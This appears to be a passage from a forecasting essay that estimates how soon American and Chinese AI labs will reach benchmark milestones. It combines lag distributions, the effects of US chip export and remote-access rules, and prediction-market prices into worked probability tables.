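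| Capability arrives anyway | Flagships keep to roughly their old schedule, and the lag stays at six or seven months | Labs that lost overseas compute fall behind labs that never relied on it |

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, but he also expects the shift to domestic hardware to make the Chinese industry less vulnerable later. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

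Triolo also offers the closest thing to a comparison group. He says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia and domestic hardware, and that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. All four face roughly the same distillation crackdown, so a slowdown at Moonshot and Alibaba alone would point to the remote-access rule, while a slowdown at all four would better fit the crackdown or a general shortage.

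The comparison will be rough. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, so it may compete with DeepSeek and Z.ai for the same limited supply. The rule would then slow those two labs, though it wasn't aimed at them. Alibaba can fall back on its own chips. Each of the four labs will probably release only one or two flagship models in 2027, and one failed training run could be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

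## Combining the evidence in one forecast

The comparison between Chinese labs will take most of 2027, but forecasters have to give numbers now. They can answer all three questions about a milestone with one calculation, because a follower's arrival date is the leader's arrival date plus a lag.

The example milestone is a set score on a broad test of general ability, somewhat above what any public model has reached. Only public releases count, and the window runs from 5 December 2026 to 5 December 2027. The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates for any real test.

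1. Split the window into quarters and give each one a chance that the first lab arrives in it. Here every quarter gets 20%, which makes 80% in all and leaves a 20% chance that nobody arrives.
2. Treat each arrival as if it came in the middle of its quarter, after 1.5, 4.5, 7.5 or 10.5 months. A follower then has 10.5, 7.5, 4.5 or 1.5 months left.
3. For each of those remaining times, estimate the chance that the follower's lag is no longer than that.
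4. Multiply each quarter's chance of a first arrival by the chance that the follower makes it, and add up the four products.

As a formula, with *t* for the month in which the first lab arrives:

P(follower in the window) = sum over quarters of P(first lab arrives at *t*) × P(lag ≤ 12 − *t*)

In the illustration, a Chinese developer has an 85% chance of lagging by at most 10.5 months, a 60% chance of at most 7.5 months, a 10% chance of at most 4.5 months, and a zero chance of at most 1.5 months. For a second American lab, the nine measured gaps between leading labs can be used directly. Eight were shorter than 4.5 months, and two of the nine were shorter than 1.5 months.

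| First lab arrives | Chance | Months left | Second US lab follows in time | Chinese developer follows in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 20 January 2027 | 20% | 10.5 | 89% | 85% |
| about 20 April | 20% | 7.5 | 89% | 60% |
| about 20 July | 20% | 4.5 | 89% | 10% |
| about 20 October | 20% | 1.5 | 22% | 0% |
| Whole window | 80% | | 58% | 31% |

The bottom row for the followers comes from these sums:

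- second US lab: 0.20 × (0.89 + 0.89 + 0.89 + 0.22) = 58%
- Chinese developer: 0.20 × (0.85 + 0.60 + 0.10 + 0) = 31%

If any lab reaches the milestone within the twelve months, there is a 72% chance that a second American lab also does (58 ÷ 80) and a 39% chance that a Chinese developer does (31 ÷ 80). The Chinese developer's overall chance is 31%, and 17 of those points depend on an American lab reaching the milestone in the first quarter.

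The calculation treats the lag as independent of the arrival date, which is only roughly true. When a milestone is reached in January, several labs were often already close to it, so the others may follow quickly. That would raise the Chinese figure a little.

It also assumes that an American lab reaches the milestone first. For broad tests, that is a safe assumption in 2027. In July, scaling01 used the old version of the Artificial Analysis index to project that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 and that Chinese models as a group would pass American ones late that year, but by late November Moonshot trailed by 18 points on the rebuilt index. When the same method was applied to the Epoch index, the Chinese and American trend lines never crossed. For a narrow skill like building web pages, where Kimi K3 led in July, a forecaster would have to allow for a Chinese lab getting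 there first.

### Counting the export controls once

The measured Chinese lag of about seven months already includes whatever delay export controls caused, so lengthening it to account for the controls would count that delay twice. The controls began in October 2022, and every lag in the record dates from 2023 or later, when Chinese developers were already short of chips.

In the illustration, three extra months of lag turn the chances of 85%, 60%, 10% and 0 into 60%, 10%, 0 and 0. The Chinese figure becomes:

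0.20 × (0.60 + 0.10 + 0 + 0) = 14%

The 80% for the first lab stays the same, but a forecaster who adds the three months for controls that were already in force more than halves the answer without any new evidence. Applying the same adjustment to an earlier year can reveal the error. Adding three months in 2024 or 2025 would have given an expected lag of about ten months, when the measured average was seven.

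The measured lags span the tightenings of October 2023 and December 2024 as well as the loosening of 2025. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes controls that BIS has expanded progressively since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". If Washington had closed another gap of the usual size in 2027, the base rate would already roughly allow for it. Only a bigger change than usual, in either direction, justifies changing the lag.

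The November 2026 rule probably qualifies, because it targets the route that Chinese labs were using. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called rented cloud computing "a path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't import the best chips.

Until November the labs could rent chips, and the lags depend on what the labs could do in practice. A forecast therefore needs to adjust for the loss of that option, even though the law hasn't changed by BIS's reading of its own 2023 rule, which The National Law Review explains with some sarcasm.

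American companies tightened their defences against distillation during 2026, so lags measured in November 2026 already include some of the effect, while the 2023–2025 average includes almost none. A forecaster who starts from the November figure should therefore add less to the lag for the crackdown than one who starts from the older average.

### How much to add for the November rule

A reasonable upper estimate is that the rule would delay one exposed lab, Moonshot, by three months in answering a rival's new mark. The Business Times reported that losing all overseas computing could stretch the gap between Moonshot's major releases from six months to 12 or more. If a rival sets a new mark on a random day, the average wait for Moonshot's next release is three months with a six-month gap and six months with a 12-month gap. The estimate excludes any loss of quality from training with fewer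 chips.

The lag formula gives a similar estimate, adding four months for a lab that loses half its compute and a little over two months for one that loses a third.

For a question about any Chinese developer, the added delay should be smaller, because the date depends on whichever lab gets there first. DeepSeek and Z.ai have less to lose from the rule than Moonshot and Alibaba. If Moonshot slips by three months and DeepSeek doesn't slip at all, the lag for "any Chinese developer" grows by between zero and three months, depending on which of them would have been first and by how much.

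A forecaster can spread the probability over three outcomes:

| Effect on the quickest Chinese lab | Weight | Chinese developer in the window |
|---|---|---|
| No extra lag | 40% | 31% |
| 1.5 months longer | 40% | 22–23% |
| Three months longer | 20% | 14% |

The lag chances in the middle row come from linear interpolation between the four given points. The weighted average is 24%. The weights are guesses, but any sensible set gives an average between about 20% and 28%, so the November rule changes the forecast by perhaps 3 to 11 points in this illustration.

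A three-month delay pushes a Chinese model out of the forecast window only if the model would have arrived in the window's last three months, from early September to early December 2027. A model delayed from March to June still counts, so the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 has almost no effect on the forecast by itself.

The adjustment depends on the models due next autumn. With three months of pretraining and two of tuning, a lab would start training them between April and July, after the licence deadline of 17 February. The rule's timing is about as bad as it could be for this forecast window. For a window ending in June 2027, the right adjustment would be close to zero.

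### What could cancel the adjustment

Some of the rule's effect depends on how strictly the government enforces it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, wrote in May that the effect of controls on cloud computing would depend on their scope, the technical robustness of enforcement and some awkward definitions. The text of the November rule settles part of this. It covers access through intermediaries, according to The National Law Review, and it applies to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold.

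Enforcement looks less settled. BIS's press release unusually described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS now has to decide on licences case by case under this rule, whose legal basis companies may challenge. Even if the rule stays in force, generous licensing would cancel most of the adjustment.

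Chinese chips could fill some of the gap. When Kimi K3 came out, AP's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026) noted that Moonshot is a partner of Huawei and hadn't said what hardware it used. But a person who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the capacity available in China could not make up for the loss of overseas computing. Domestic chips are more likely to help labs that have already adapted their software to them. This is another reason to put weight on the zero row for "any Chinese developer" and to be more pessimistic about Moonshot in particular.

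Open-weight releases are the least discussed way around the rule. A lab that can't afford a frontier pretraining run can download another developer's model and do only the post-training, using rented chips that fall below the rule's threshold. In one small example, the American company Abacus.AI tuned Kimi K3 into Smaug-Agentic. The tuned model scored 82.47 in August on the coding average of LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly rewrite the questions, against 81.45 for K3 itself, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

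A Chinese lab could do the same with a strong open model from anywhere, so a single well-supplied developer that publishes its weights can keep the others from falling far behind. They fall further behind if the Chinese labs that still have compute stop publishing, as Alibaba has with Qwen 4. Tuning an existing model brings a lab only to the level of the best open weights or somewhat beyond, so it helps more with matching an old frontier than with reaching a new one.

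### What traders were paying

Real-money markets offer an outside check, though on a different question. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. In 2026, both had contracts on whether a Chinese model would top the rankings on Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots.

| Contract | Date | Price of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, Chinese model ranked first before 2026 | December 2025 | 3% |
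| Polymarket, Chinese company has the best model by 31 December 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 8% |
| Kalshi, Chinese model ranked first before 2027 | early June 2026 | 12% |

The December 2025 price comes from Robinhood's *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?*, the May price from Orrery's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* (2026), and the June price from Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*. All three sites relay the exchanges' prices.

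The 2026 contracts had less than a year to run. If the chance per day is constant, Polymarket's 8% over 227 days becomes 1 − 0.92^(365/227), or about 13%, over a full year. Kalshi's 12% over about 210 days becomes about 20%.

Both figures are rightly below the illustration's 31%, because topping a ranking is much harder than matching a past frontier. In the illustration, a Chinese lab succeeds by reaching a fixed level that an American lab reached months earlier, even if the American lab is far ahead again by then. To win the Arena contract, a Chinese model has to beat every other company's current models. That requires a lag below zero, and the illustration assigns zero probability to any lag under 1.5 months.

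Traders went as high as 8 to 12% partly because Arena's text ranking is close, with the best Chinese model only 39 points behind in March. The wording of Polymarket's contract also raises the odds, because it pays if a Chinese model leads at any time before the end of the year, even for a day, provided that its score is strictly higher than all the others.

That wording mattered for Kimi K3 in July. Fortune (2026) reported that the model surprised many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, and that an Arena ranking had put it first. AP specified that this was the ranking for building web pages. The contracts settle on the general text ranking without the adjustment for writing style, so K3's first place for web pages did not trigger a payout.

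Prices published after K3 are for contracts on which company will be first on 31 December, which is harder than leading at some point before then. On 29 July, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model* listed DeepSeek at 2%, xAI at 3%, OpenAI at 9% and Google at 12%. On 14 August, *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), from the Brazilian outlet Lance!, gave Kalshi's prices as 66.2% for Anthropic, 14.5% for OpenAI and 9.4% for xAI. Those three add up to about 90%, which leaves about 10% for Google and all Chinese companies combined.

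Two weeks later, Kalshi's contract on LiveBench's coding average had no bids for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu. K3 ranked ninth, 4.5 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5. So a month after the year's most celebrated Chinese release, traders still didn't expect a Chinese company to finish 2026 in first place.

A contract on leading at any time also loses value as the days run out. At the daily rate implied by Polymarket's May price, a contract still open on 5 December, with 26 days left, would be worth about 1 cent.

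These prices should be treated as rough estimates. By mid-June, 195 people had traded Polymarket's contract on a Chinese company, for $25,000 in total, according to the trading-data site Struct. In mid-May, Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* had ByteDance at 15%, Z.ai at 11% and DeepSeek at 10%, while the contract on any Chinese company stood at 8 or 9%. The chance that some Chinese company leads can't be lower than the chance that ByteDance does. The two contracts use slightly different rules, rank in one and score in the other, but thin trading is the likelier explanation for the mismatch. Z.ai's price was based on $82 of trades and Alibaba's 9% on none. Orrery's July page showed placeholder entries such as "Company B" at 50%.

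Thin markets also tend to overprice unlikely events. A trader who thinks 8% is too high has to tie up 92 cents until the end of December to gain 8 cents if the event doesn't happen. At 4% interest, 92 cents would earn about 2.3 cents elsewhere in that time, so a price of 8% can persist even if most traders believe the chance is nearer 6%.

Kalshi's main contract had much more money in it, over $8.7 million by mid-August, but prices in a large market can also be far from informed opinion. On the coding contract, traders put Anthropic near 60%, while a panel of eight experts gave it a median of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. The panel also gave 9.5% to a company that Kalshi hadn't listed. If that company won, every listed contract would pay nothing.

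### Which inputs move each answer

Each row of the table changes one thing in the illustration and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Any lab | Second US lab | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 58% | 31% |
| First arrival 15% a quarter instead of 20% | 60% | 43% | 23% |
| Same 80%, arriving late (5, 15, 25 and 35% by quarter) | 80% | 48% | 16% |
| Same 80%, arriving early (35, 25, 15 and 5%) | 80% | 68% | 46% |
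| All lags three months longer | 80% | 40% | 14% |
| All lags three months shorter | 80% | 73% | 50% |
| November rule, weighted as above | 80% | 58% | 24% |

The row for shorter lags treats negative gaps as zero and assumes a 95% chance that a Chinese lag is at most 13.5 months.

When the question is whether anyone will reach a milestone, the forecast depends only on the first arrival, so a forecaster should put nearly all the effort into base rates and trends. Lags and chip rules matter only through any effect that Chinese competition has on American labs.

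For a second American lab, the chance that any lab reaches the milestone and the lag behind the first lab affect the forecast by similar amounts. But there is little reason to expect the gaps among American labs to grow by three months. On the old Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found OpenAI and Anthropic on practically the same trajectory. So the chance that the first lab reaches the milestone at all matters most, followed by when it does.

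The Chinese figure is sensitive to nearly everything, and most of all to factors unrelated to US policy. Moving the same 80% towards the start or the end of the year changes the figure by 30 points, while the November rule changes it by seven.

Milestones on a steep trend arrive late in the twelve months, so the row for late arrivals is often the realistic one. For example, the central date for the 160-hour time horizon is 9.2 months away, and the 72% chance of reaching it within the year splits by quarter into about 1%, 17%, 30% and 24%. With the same lags as before, the three answers are 72%, 48% and 14%. The last of these, a Chinese developer's chance, is less than half of the illustration's 31%, although the chance of a first arrival has hardly dropped.

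The kind of milestone matters even more. If a Chinese lab needs one to three months, as on public coding and web-building tests, its chance in the illustration is 65%. If it needs seven to 14 months, as for new abilities on private or very hard tests, its chance is 11%. (The 65% is higher than the second US lab's 58% only because the nine American gaps come from a mixture of milestones. On an easy public test the American labs would be quicker too.)

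Forecasters can also go wrong by using a backward-looking lag where they need a forward-looking one. The same four steps, applied to scaling01's forward-looking lags and their uncertainty ranges, give about 22% for Moonshot (a lag of 8.6 months) and 8% for all Chinese models (11 months). Using K3's backward-looking lag of roughly five months would have given far more than 31%.

### Signals during the year

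The passage of time will change the forecast more than any announcement. The next table shows how the illustrative forecast changes with news about the first lab, or without it.

| Situation | Any lab | Second US lab | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US lab arrives around 20 January | 100% | 89% | 85% |
| Nobody has arrived by early March | 75% | 50% | 18% |
| Nobody has arrived by early June | 67% | 37% | 3% |
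| Nobody has arrived by early September | 50% | 11% | 0% |

If the first lab reaches the milestone early, the forecaster should immediately raise the probability for a Chinese lab to nearly three times its earlier value. If no lab has reached it by June, that probability falls almost to zero, even though the first lab still has a two-in-three chance. Forecasters who update only when there is news will miss this drop. Assuming a constant chance per quarter may also be wrong after a quiet spring. If the trend in test scores has continued and the threshold is close, the forecaster should raise the chances for the remaining quarters, which increases the first lab's probability but adds little to a Chinese follower's.

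BIS takes comments on the chip rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked data centres. Raising the threshold would shrink the adjustment. After 17 February it should become clearer how many existing data centres got licences. If most did, the Chinese figure should return to near 31%. If Chinese labs lose their clusters in Malaysia and Singapore without finding others in Europe, it should be closer to 14%.

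Kimi K4 is the most useful single release to watch. A strong K4 in the first quarter would show that the lab had stockpiled enough computing power or rented it elsewhere, and would be a reason to put the probability of "no extra lag" above 40%. A slip to the middle of the year would confirm the adjustment but would not justify a larger one.

Evidence from models trained in China on Chinese chips will arrive more slowly but applies to more labs. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the performance of models "fully trained on domestic AI chips" will be the real benchmark from now on. If DeepSeek's V5 is such a model and scores within seven months of the frontier on private tests, at least one lab can stay that close using domestic chips, which is enough for a forecast about "any Chinese developer."

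Release-day scores for any of these models are best treated as provisional. When K3 came out, scaling01 first inferred its score on the Epoch index from its Artificial Analysis result and got 158.3. Once Epoch AI had run some of its own tests, the estimate fell to 155.5. At the frontier's recent pace, the first estimate put K3 about 2.4 months closer to the frontier than the second did. Shortening every Chinese lag by 2.4 months would have raised the illustration's 31% to about 46%. Results on private tests usually follow within weeks, and a wait that short matters little in a twelve-month forecast.

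Gaps in a rival's product line can help forecast when a second American lab will match the leader. In the August panel on coding models, seven of the eight members thought the most likely upset would come from OpenAI, which had not yet released a GPT-5.6 model under its Codex coding brand. When a major lab has not yet released a type of model that it has always made before, a release that could match the leader may be close.
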